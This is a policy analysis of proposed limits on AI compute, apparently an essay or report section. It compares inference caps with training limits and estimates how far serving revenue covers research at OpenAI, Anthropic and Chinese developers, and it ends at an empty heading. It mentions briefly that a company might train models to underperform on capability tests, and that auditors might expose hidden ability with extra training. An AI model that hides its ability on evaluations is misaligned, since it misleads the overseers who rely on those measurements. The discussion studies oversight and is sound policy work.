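China has the clearest examples of developers that train advanced models with little income from customers. The annualized AI revenue of six leading Chinese firms is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to the October 2026 Epoch AI report that 张 summarizes. Each of the six has some other source of money.

| Developer | Annualized AI revenue, 2026 | Other money |
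|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about $4 billion | advertising |
| Alibaba | about $2.4 billion | online shopping, cloud computing |
| Z.ai | about $1.8 billion | share sales |
| Moonshot AI | about $1 billion | private investors, state funds |
| DeepSeek | about $1 billion | founder's hedge fund, private investors |
| MiniMax | about $0.8 billion | share sales, with Alibaba as a large shareholder |

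The figures are rough. Rhodium Group estimates DeepSeek's figure at only $500 million, and the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly reflect sales of access to their models.

Epoch AI finds that these companies earn money in five ways: consumer apps, paid access to models, custom systems for businesses and governments, license fees, and extra business for their other products. The apps have many users who pay little. MiniMax's apps had about 28 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom about 6 percent paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7 percent. Paid access to models is also hard to profit from when rivals can host the same weights, as Z.ai found. Custom systems were more profitable for Z.ai, with a margin of nearly 49 percent in 2025, but each one is expensive to deliver and maintain, and the company has been moving away from them.

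DeepSeek comes closest to what the argument predicts. It receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models, because most of them use other hosts, and it devotes more than 70 percent of its compute to training. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, initially funded the company through the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). A cap on DeepSeek's own serving would take away a small business and leave most of its work untouched. But DeepSeek is preparing to list on the Shanghai stock exchange, and its new shareholders may care more about sales than Liang did.

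The independent developers rely on investors far more than on customers. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to Rhodium Group figures cited in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The 2026 total is nearly six times their combined annualized revenue, so it could have replaced a full year of sales several times over if a cap had eliminated them.

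Some of that money comes from larger rivals. Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat, has invested in all five startups that WireScreen (2026) calls China's "AI tigers", and Alibaba has invested in three. Both train their own frontier models. A capped startup might therefore survive by becoming more dependent on a competitor.

The other backer is the state. State funds and related institutions made about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, by Rhodium Group's count. Their share was 47 percent in chips and servers, where banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14 percent. Rhodium Group expects the more aggressive state investment to stay focused on chips rather than developers, but developers do get some state money. WireScreen traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, and China Daily reports that the state chip fund was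 in talks to lead a funding round of more than 50 billion yuan for DeepSeek.

China's large technology companies also have limited funds for training. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Their advertising and shopping businesses depend on Chinese households, whose spending growth has slowed. Rhodium Group concludes that further expansion probably depends on the stock market, since revenue is far behind that of American rivals. The whole Chinese buildout is only 15 to 20 percent as large as the American one. Chinese developers could keep training under a cap, but chip shortages already limit the scale.

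### Which developers a cap would favor

If developers need money from outside AI services to keep training, a cap would change the competition between them as well as the pace of research. Alphabet, Meta and ByteDance could pay for the next model with advertising revenue, and a Chinese startup could turn to the state or to Tencent. OpenAI is unprofitable and has no parent company, so it would have to persuade investors to keep funding it while its sales stood still. An agreement meant to slow everyone would then give conglomerates and state-backed developers an advantage over companies that depend on AI sales.

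Anthropic does not fit this pattern well. It depends on AI sales, but its cash reserve is larger than those of most conglomerates, and its operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026 while Alphabet and Meta were heading toward negative free cash flow. For the next few years, cash reserves may matter more than having a second business.

A cap may hurt small developers most. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion. Its revenue then grew fourteenfold, which helped it raise the money it now holds. If governments had frozen each company's serving in mid-2025, Anthropic would have stayed a modest business without its present savings, while Google would still have had its advertising revenue. A cap imposed today would do the same to any small developer that might otherwise have grown as Anthropic did.

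One objection is that parent companies and governments expect something in return for their money. Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares in June 2026, and its share price then fell 6 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Meta's share price fell 5 to 7 percent after a report that it was considering a share sale to help pay for that year's capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, and neither company cut its research as a result. Still, a conglomerate's managers have to explain to shareholders why they are training models, which is harder if a treaty limits how many people may use them. A founder who controls the votes, as Meta's does, can more easily ignore shareholders' complaints.

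ByteDance shows how the return on training can depend on serving. Its video model, Seedance, has made short online dramas much cheaper to produce, and producers advertise them on its Douyin app to find viewers. At the peak, advertisers of AI-made dramas were spending about 120 million yuan a day on ByteDance's platforms, according to an industry source in 张's article. Producers make these dramas by running the model, so a cap on serving would reduce both the number of dramas and the advertising for them. ByteDance could still pay for training out of its other income, but it would have less reason to.

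Governments usually want something other than profit. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* explains that China invests through government guidance funds, which channel state money toward industrial goals. If the goal is for factories and hospitals to use AI, a model that few of them are allowed to run is a poor investment, and the state might spend the money on something else. If the goal is military strength or independence from American technology, the state may accept a model that hardly anyone uses. State funding would therefore probably last longest for the projects the public could see least.

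Much would also depend on how governments divided the permitted inference. If they did it by past use, the companies with the most customers would keep them, which would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from Google and Meta but shut out newcomers. In China, ByteDance's cloud business handled about half of the large-model traffic on public clouds in 2025, so it would start with a similar share of the allowance. An auction would let newcomers in, but Alphabet could use its advertising profits to outbid them. Equal allowances for every developer would help small companies most, but would also cut service to existing customers the most, because the largest developers would have to turn away most of the people they now serve.

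## The case for limiting training and leaving serving free

Governments could instead agree to limit training and leave developers free to serve customers, or even require them to. Serving would occupy the chips that research gave up and so keep them from running experiments. Revenue from customers would compensate developers for some of the research they forgo, and the public would keep its AI services. Such a limit would also build on existing compute thresholds, none of which attaches any duty to inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

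Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 give a sense of how far extra serving revenue could compensate a company for a limit on training. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute that year, 40 percent of it on serving. If a rule had required it to use 70 percent for serving, it would have had about 76 percent more inference to sell for the same compute bill. At unchanged prices, its revenue would have risen from $4.5 billion to $7.9 billion, and the amount it needed from investors and reserves would have fallen from $5.2 billion to $1.8 billion.

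Prices would probably fall if every developer put that much more inference on the market at once. The effect on revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. At an elasticity of 1, developers would have to cut prices by 43 percent to sell the extra inference, and their revenue would not change. At an elasticity below 1, they would sell more inference but earn less revenue.

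Some buyers appear to be waiting for compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. But Gan also reports that, according to the 2026 accounts of one frontier developer, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. To raise paying customers' share to 70 percent, that developer would have to sell at least 2.6 times as much inference. If the rule counted free users as customers, it could give some of that inference away instead, but it would earn little from doing so.

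### Minimum shares for serving and safety

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. The AI Futures Project responded with proposals for American law, and it would use broadly similar ones in an international agreement.

The simplest limit on training is a pause. Each company could use its compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap. Companies could generate training data in advance and save it for later, and their engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

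Some training could then resume under two minimum requirements. A company would use at least about 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least about 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most about 5 percent for making models more capable.

A company could get around the serving floor with a customer's help. Suppose it sells inference to a friendly firm, which has the model attempt millions of programming tasks, grades the attempts and sends back the good ones. This would count as serving a customer, but it would also produce training data for the company's next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders, and not to train on customers' data or any other data they retain from serving.

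The safety floor has a different weakness, because most research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator knows less about the research than the company does. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the research they do on this compute, so a company that used it for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best code and methods out of these experiments. The group would start with a floor of about 5 percent, let companies withhold some details with an auditor's approval, and raise the floor to 25 percent once the system worked.

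Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the shares, and whistleblowers would be a second safeguard. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates tracking compute by use as moderately to highly feasible, since companies probably keep close records to control costs and plan infrastructure. The difficulty, according to the paper, is deciding which category each use belongs to.

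As an alternative to the floors, the AI Futures Project also suggests that companies be allowed to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when progress was fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be furthest behind the newest ones. The group would ideally limit risk directly, though this would take longer to prepare. Outside assessors would judge whether a company's work exceeded a ceiling such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

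Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, mention a looser version, with 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research and development.

### How much the floors would slow research

To project the effect of the floors, the AI Futures Project assumes that they begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. It also assumes that published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. The effective share for capabilities is therefore 10 percent.

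Gan provides an equation that makes it possible to put numbers on this. The model covers the period from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Following the AI Futures Project's own example, it takes this to last 18 months at full speed. In the baseline version,

**speed of progress = productivity of the current model × √(research share × total compute)**

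Total compute doubles every six months, and research gets half of it at full speed. If the share drops to an effective 10 percent, research at any given date and capability level runs at √(0.1/0.5), or about 45 percent, of its former speed, and the 18 months lengthen to about 28. If safety research did nothing for capabilities, the effective share would be 5 percent and the 18 months would lengthen to about 33.

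About half of the ten-month delay comes early, which the AI Futures Project fears would happen with any fixed limit. Under the floors, AI that would have arrived after 6 months at full speed arrives after about 11. The last 6 months of full-speed progress, when the systems are most dangerous, take only about 8 months, because total compute has by then grown so much that even a small share of it is large.

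Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking the compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51 percent. Customers lose about 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period. Also allowing cuts to capabilities research improves the result by less than one percentage point, which is a difficulty for a policy whose cuts fall almost entirely on research.

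But that result depends on the starting split. If research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, cutting research becomes the better way to increase safety because each cut causes less delay. The developer that spends at least 73 percent of its money on things other than serving paying customers is probably above that threshold, although some of that spending may not be for research. The catastrophe probabilities are assumptions, so the model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how dangerous any of them would be.

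### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The floors limit research as a share of each company's compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes absolute limits instead. It is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, possibly for decades.

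The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations. Developers had already passed that level when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24. Existing models could receive up to 10^23 operations of further training. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

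Member countries would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but consider it necessary. They cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years of research, a run at the 10^24 limit could match an earlier run nine times as large, or about three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

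Existing applications would stay available because the draft would let the chips keep running. Within 120 days, countries would place every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in facilities open to inspection. Private owners could keep their chips and go on serving the models they had. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that serve one, and inspectors could use this difference to check them. Slow cables between the chips would permit serving but effectively prevent large-scale training. The coalition could also exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars from the training limits.

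Even so, Scher and colleagues' draft could limit serving. If inspectors could not tell whether a data center was obeying the rules, its operator would have to switch it off. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that countries might have to shut down most of their chips for a time if an international pause began without preparation. The draft would also let the coalition cap yearly chip production at enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. Developers could then keep today's customers but would have little room for new ones, much as they would under an inference cap at today's level.

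The larger problem is that the draft relies on models being harmless to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that simply running existing AI did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They add that if a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures.

That point may be close. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved an improvement of 97 percent, against 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. A version of the agreement that started from today's models would have to monitor what people used them for, as well as how developers trained new ones.

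*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numerical limits but would let a developer go ahead with a proposed training run if the new international agency did not respond or ask for more time within 30 days.

### Other proposals that permit or limit serving

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international deal, calls for what Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, lasting perhaps a decade. Companies would have to publish their AI research, but conversations with customers would stay private. The plan eventually restricts compute, and therefore serving. In the 2030s, countries limit growth to one doubling a year by trading compute permits, and the proceeds go to citizens. That limit would probably constrain a company far less than a cap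 at today's level of use.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes using human inspectors rather than new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, reading internal messages, code and records of compute use. They could limit post-training, monitor how much compute went to internal inference, and check that some data centers could only serve models. They could also stop a company from releasing a model that had gained too much ability in post-training, so customers' access to new models would depend on the inspectors.

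IFP is more cautious about slowing AI work. It proposes that governments identify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and act only if companies cross a set threshold. Incentives would then shift compute and staff toward inference, new applications and safety work. Without such a plan, IFP warns, a frightened public might push politicians toward cruder measures, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centers, which would restrict serving as well as research.

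### A fixed share of a growing total

A limit set as a percentage of compute weakens as companies grow. Suppose a rule cuts research from 50 percent of a developer's compute to 5 percent, while total compute quadruples every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's has. Research compute returns to its original level once the total has grown tenfold, which takes log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years. A larger research allowance or faster growth would shorten that time.

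| Research share after the cut (from 50 percent) | Time to regain old size if compute quadruples yearly | Time to regain old size if compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 percent | 14 months | 28 months |
| 5 percent | 20 months | 40 months |

The first row corresponds to the 80/20 split, and the second to the 70/25/5 floors if safety research advances capabilities as the AI Futures Project assumes.

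After that date, the developer would still have only a tenth of the research compute it would have had without the cut. In effect, the rule sets research compute back by 20 months and then lets it grow at the old rate. That may be about the longest delay that would be useful in an American law. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted, so the United States could not slow down alone for much longer than that. An international agreement meant to last a decade would need a stronger rule.

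The group replies that governments would measure what the newest models could do, including unreleased ones, and raise the floors if progress was too fast. They might use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, along with private tests that companies could not prepare for. A company might train its models to do badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability emerged.

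To keep compute for capabilities research from growing while total compute quadrupled every year, governments would have to cut its share from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent after one year and 0.3 percent after two. Safety research would then be the main problem. If its published results advanced capabilities as much as another 5 percent of total compute would, that contribution would keep growing with total compute even after the capabilities share reached zero. Governments would also have to lower the safety floor or find a better way to separate the two kinds of research.

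An absolute limit like MIRI's avoids this problem because it stays at 10^24 operations however many chips a company owns. But unrestricted serving gives developers another way to make AI more capable. According to *Beyond Training*, an ability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training may need only 10^24 if the model uses much more compute on each answer, for example by trying many times or reasoning for longer.

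Using more inference to get around a training limit would be expensive. Ord estimated that ten times more inference on a task is worth three to ten times more pre-training. At that rate, making up for a hundredfold gap in training would take between a hundred and more than ten thousand times as much inference per answer, and the gains often level off before that point. A few wealthy customers might still pay for it on the problems they cared about most.

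### What developers could do with the money and the chips

Serving revenue makes this approach attractive, but developers could save it for the day the limit ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) raises a similar concern about limits that expire on a fixed date. Developers who expect no renewal could spend the remaining time preparing for a burst of development, and governments might have to tighten the limits to compensate.

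The chips used to serve customers may matter more than the revenue from serving them. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and the floors last two years, during which its compute quadruples annually. At the end it has 1,600 units, of which 80 go to capabilities research. If the chips that served customers can also train models, the developer can return to using half its compute for research and immediately have 800 units for it, without borrowing or building a new data center. Customers' share of compute would fall from 70 percent to perhaps 45.

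The AI Futures Project calls such unused potential "dry tinder". Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates its possible effect under *AI 2040*, using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. In the plan, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, progress that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same progress could take as little as a day. A developer under an inference cap during those years would probably have bought fewer chips, so the burst would be smaller. Supporters of free serving have to answer this argument for cutting off revenue.

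One answer is to avoid a fixed end date. Scher and colleagues would keep their agreement in force until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, for instance after safety researchers had built up years of successes. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Without a known end date, a developer has less reason to hoard. But Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever conditions governments choose, whether or not AI has become safer.

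Kokotajlo's answer is to destroy the extra compute if the deal breaks down. Under *AI 2040*, most American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and most Chinese ones in Canada, within America's reach. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other. Forethought doubts that governments could detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that they would want to. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers only by accepting the loss of its own. Both countries would lose a large part of their economies, and customers would lose their AI services. By then, American researchers might already have copied their new models elsewhere.

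Forethought leans toward limiting the chips from the start. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, and developers would make progress slowly through better software. MIRI's optional cap on chip production is a milder version. Either would shrink the stockpile, but would also leave developers with little extra capacity for customers. The proposal would then resemble a total-compute cap, and users would bear some of the burden it was meant to spare them.

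The same revenue could pay for lobbying. Finke notes that an expiry date would give interested parties a moment to organize around. Forethought points to Nvidia, which successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. The AI Futures Project considers well-run risk assessments better overall than fixed compute shares, but expects companies to pressure the assessors. Compute shares apply to every company equally, and a numerical limit makes it easier to expose a bribe to ignore a breach.

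A developer might also lobby to keep the limit if it earned more from serving and spent less on research, especially if the limit kept rivals from catching up. *AI 2040* would remove much of that benefit by making companies publish their research. Kokotajlo expects many firms to reach the same level and sell equivalent products, which would push prices down. Developers would then have less money for a burst of training or for lobbying, but also less of the profit that was supposed to compensate them for accepting the limit.

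## How much of the training bill serving revenue covers

An inference cap can reduce research funding only to the extent that developers depend on revenue from customers. In 2024 and 2025, the surplus from serving would have covered less than half of research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, even before staff costs. That changed for Anthropic in 2026, and its revenue from customers now covers almost all of its costs, including research. OpenAI's still covers less than half of its costs.

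### The accounts for 2024 and 2025

The oldest usable figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Both estimates are based on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. OpenAI put its training compute at $3 billion. It also listed $1 billion of other research compute, a cost it had spread over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024.

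With revenue of about $3.7 billion, OpenAI had a serving surplus of $1.9 billion and a coverage ratio of 0.38. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years, research compute would come to $6 billion and the ratio would fall to 0.32. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites another set of leaked figures in a note, with revenue of $4 billion and inference and hosting costs of $2.4 billion. The resulting surplus of $1.6 billion, divided by $5 billion of research compute, also gives a ratio of 0.32.

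Salaries, administration and sales also cost $1.6 billion in those figures, not counting pay in shares. These costs used up the entire surplus, so OpenAI needed about $5 billion from outside for its research. A cap that halved its revenue that year would have hurt, but investors were already providing as much money as all its research cost.

The 2024 estimate relies on projections for the last quarter and leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. A cap covering every host would also limit Microsoft's sales, and Microsoft passes some of that revenue on to OpenAI.

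For Anthropic in 2025, the ratio of 0.44 rests on leaked projections that the company itself considered optimistic. Actual revenue was $4.585 billion, close to the projected $4.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The gap was larger for compute. The growth rates in Anthropic's later filings imply that it spent about $7.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, while the leaked serving and training costs add up to $6.8 billion.

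The filings do not divide the extra $0.6 billion between serving and research. The coverage ratio was 0.40 if all of it was research compute and 0.31 if all of it was serving. The leaked figure of 0.44 therefore looks slightly too high, but serving revenue covered well under half of the training bill in any case.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI took their revenue and compute costs from those accounts, so the ratios for these two companies are based on better evidence than the ratios for American developers.

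| Developer | Period | Revenue ($ million) | Serving compute ($ million) | Research compute ($ million) | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 3,700 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 0.38 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,500 | 2,700 | 4,100 | 0.44 |
| MiniMax | first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 38 | 142 | 0.11 |
| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | 27 | 9 | 183 | 0.10 |

Customer revenue could have paid for about a tenth of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. Z.ai's actual share was probably lower, because much of its revenue came from custom systems that need staff as well as chips. If a cap had ended both companies' serving in 2025, their research budgets would have fallen by about 10 percent, assuming investors did not react.

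### Whether GPT-5 repaid its own research

Some executives reply that yearly accounts make AI look less profitable than it is. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both argued that each model earns back its own development cost, and that the companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, larger model. If so, a developer whose costs stopped growing could soon finance its research from sales.

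Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI tested this claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI's accounts are not broken down by model, so the researchers treated everything the company sold in those four months as a single bundle, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions. They published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March, after people familiar with the matter gave them new information. They raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered their estimate of sales and marketing costs.

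They estimate the bundle's revenue at about $6 billion. OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, so they used an average close to $1.5 billion a month.

Inference was the largest cost of the GPT-5 period, at about $4 billion. OpenAI's margin after inference was reportedly 33 percent for the whole year, which implies about $8.8 billion of inference on $13.1 billion of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues assigned the GPT-5 period a share of that cost proportional to its revenue and added a little for servers and networks. The $4 billion includes the cost of answering free users, who used 40 to 50 percent of serving compute.

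Sevilla and colleagues then added $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for offices, lawyers and administration. For the staff figure, they guessed that 40 percent of pay belonged to running models rather than research, the same as inference's share of compute.

OpenAI kept about $2 billion after inference costs alone, a margin of around 30 percent. After its other costs it roughly broke even, with a central margin estimate of minus 5 percent and a range from minus 30 to plus 10. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate agreement, and counting that payment would have put it at a loss. The study left the payment out because it divides profits between two companies and does not reflect what a model costs to run.

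Assigning research costs to one model is harder. OpenAI spent an estimated $15 billion on research and development in 2025, but part of that went into failed experiments, and some of the work behind GPT-5 dated back to earlier models such as o1 and o3. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in the four months between the releases of o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. The $2 billion margin covered 40 percent of that.

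Counting only four months of development favors GPT-5, because it leaves out earlier work. But the count also includes some research that will help OpenAI's later models, which makes GPT-5 look worse. The size of either correction is unclear. GPT-5 earned about $0.5 billion a month after inference costs, so it would have needed ten months to repay the uncorrected $5 billion. It had only four months because rivals were catching up, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

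Slower progress across the industry would therefore help each model recover more of its cost, because a model that stays competitive for ten months earns far more than one that lasts four. This weakens the argument that an inference cap would starve training of revenue. If the cap slowed all developers' research, they could sell each model for longer, although the cap would also limit how much inference they could sell.

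OpenAI's full accounts for 2025, which reached the public after the study, suggest that the study was somewhat generous. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If the rest of OpenAI's business had broken even, as in the GPT-5 period, the loss should have been close to the $15 billion spent on research and development. Microsoft's share of revenue would explain about $2.6 billion of the $5.9 billion difference. The rest must come from research or other expenses that exceeded the estimate. About 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue came from its investors Microsoft and SoftBank, so part of the customers' contribution was investors' money.

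In 2025, OpenAI's surplus after inference was about $4.3 billion, or 29 percent of the $15 billion it spent on research and development. If the $15 billion includes researchers' pay, the surplus would cover a larger share of research compute alone. Serving paying customers cost about $4.5 billion, so without the cost of serving free users the surplus would have been $8.6 billion, or 57 percent of research and development spending.

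### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, it spent $3.15 billion on staff and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. Other expenses were about $1.7 billion, leaving an operating loss of $693 million, or 4 percent of revenue.

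Some of those expenses used no cash. Excluding pay in shares and donations of shares, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. Its operations brought in more cash than that, but the company attributes the improvement partly to the timing of customer payments and its own bills, so it might not recur every half-year.

According to Tully, Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.08 times all its spending on compute and infrastructure, a published ratio the company calls compute efficiency. The table's ratios for the other quarters are derived from the revenue, costs and growth rates in the filings.

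| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | 0.67 to 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.55 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

The ratio tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 because Anthropic's revenue grew almost sixfold while its compute bill did not quite double. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain that Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Its payments are therefore nearly the same however much of that compute customers use, and almost all the added revenue from a surge in demand becomes profit.

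In the third quarter, by contrast, compute costs rose 77 percent and revenue 47 percent. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. That profit was its only one in seven quarters, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The third-quarter loss came mainly from costly short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations with company shares. Without that charge Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

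Prices also fell. Discounts and cheaper new versions of its models cost Anthropic about $600 million in third-quarter revenue, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares and the donations, shrank from 19 to 15 percent. On revenue of $17 billion, that still left an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, slightly more than in the previous quarter.

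Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion and earned $2.4 billion in interest on its savings. Revenue from customers and interest therefore covered all expenses, including research compute and employees' pay in shares. The 2025 accounts were audited, but the 2026 quarterly results were not. The quarterly results are still much stronger evidence than the leaked figures for earlier years, because they come from a registration filing, and a company and its directors can be liable if such a filing misleads investors.

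### What total compute reveals about serving

Compute efficiency counts serving and research compute together, so developers with very different coverage ratios can have the same efficiency. A developer with $100 of revenue and a $50 compute bill has an efficiency of 2. If $10 of that bill goes to serving, the surplus is $90 and research compute is $40, so the coverage ratio is 2.25. If $40 goes to serving, the surplus is $60 and research compute is $10, so the ratio is 6.

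The measure does set a limit, however. In general,

**coverage ratio = (revenue − serving compute) / (total compute − serving compute).**

When revenue exceeds total compute, subtracting serving compute from both raises the ratio of revenue to compute, so the coverage ratio is at least as high as compute efficiency. When revenue is below total compute, the same subtraction lowers the ratio, so the coverage ratio is at most equal to compute efficiency. Anthropic's revenue was below its total compute for the whole of 2025 and has been above it in every quarter of 2026. Its coverage ratio in the third quarter was therefore at least 1.72, however its compute was split between serving and research.

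Anthropic counts the cut that cloud companies keep as revenue and records it as an expense under sales, marketing and partnerships. This affects the result only slightly. Subtracting that entire $3.17 billion expense line from first-half revenue still leaves $1.47 of revenue per dollar of compute, and this subtracts too much because the line also covers advertising and other selling costs.

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts Anthropic's margin at 85 percent. If this is the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that served paying customers, then serving them in the first half of 2026 would have cost $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of the compute bill, and the other 73 percent would have gone elsewhere. This reading is plausible because Gan's paper on allocating frontier compute reports that one frontier developer spends at least 73 percent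 of its compute on uses other than paying customers.

On that reading, the serving surplus was $13.8 billion and the other compute cost $6.5 billion, so the coverage ratio was about 2.1. The ratio would be higher if some of the $6.5 billion went to serving free users, because less would have gone to research. A rise in the margin from 40 percent in 2025 to 85 percent within months would be remarkable, and part of it may come from a change in how the margin is defined.

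Strauss and O'Reilly want Anthropic to publish figures that would answer the question properly. Its prospectus leaves out the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) the company sells, its revenue and cost per token, and how much of the compute under contract has arrived or is in use. Oil companies have to report production, prices and costs per barrel, and Strauss and O'Reilly want American regulators to require the same for tokens, with one definition for every developer.

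They also warn that what Anthropic's profits measure is changing. Until recently, the company mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, which accountants treat more like an investment, spreading the cost over time. The ratio of revenue to compute expense for 2027 may therefore not be comparable with the ratio for 2025.

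### OpenAI in 2026

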